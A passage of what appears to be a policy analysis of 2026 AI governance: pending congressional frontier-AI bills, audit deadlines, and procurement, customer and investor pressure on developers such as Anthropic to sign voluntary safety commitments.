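The task force has also revisited the outside audits that six companies promised, without a deadline, in the September accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers now have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If this applies to every frontier developer, Microsoft and Amazon will have to hire auditors too, although they declined to sign the accord.

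These laws do not reach the non-signers that raise the most concern about misuse. In June the government used export law to make Anthropic, one of the two developers that later signed all five voluntary regimes, withdraw Fable. It has no such power over the open models that DeepSeek and Moonshot release from China.

### Bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

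- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, goes furthest. Developers of advanced models would need approval before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy and is also among the most comprehensive proposals so far.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues rightly call this a remarkable shift, since the draft Pillsbury described only six months earlier would have suspended some of those laws.

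Any of these bills would make a missing signature much less important for testing before release, because a company that hasn't signed would face the same evaluations as everyone else. Each bill would also replace White House requests with written rules. Conner wants Congress to go further and guarantee that a company can challenge a restriction in court.

Some signatories want a law too. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify its review process. Anthropic has said since June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. Such a statute would serve Anthropic's interests by imposing on its rivals the burdens of review that it already bears.

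### Government buyers, customers and investors

Softer pressure could also persuade holdouts to sign, for instance if large customers bought only from signers. There is little evidence of this so far, and some of the pressure in 2026 worked against safeguards.

The clearest case of procurement pressure is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted contract terms that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. The government was using its buying power to try to loosen a developer's restrictions, but it could use the same power to demand a safety framework or an outside audit. No government appears to have made signing one of the five regimes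 a condition of a contract.

Customers cared most about having a working model. Axios reported that when Fable became unavailable in June, companies rushed to replace it with rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Action against a signatory's model therefore sent some business to developers that have not joined most of the Western commitments. Anthropic also said that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate jailbreaks, carried "real costs" with those customers.

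Investors may have had more influence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic had reason to make peace with the administration because open hostility could have endangered its planned stock market listing. This is a journalist's plausible inference, and it concerns a company that was already signing every voluntary commitment. A listing also makes promises riskier, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements about safety.

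No holdout appears to have signed a voluntary commitment because of a contract, a customer or an investor. Laws have had more effect on holdouts. xAI rewrote its safety framework to comply with SB 53, and Meta published a fuller version of its own framework as legal deadlines approached in California and the EU. Neither company has since signed the parts of the EU Code that it refused.
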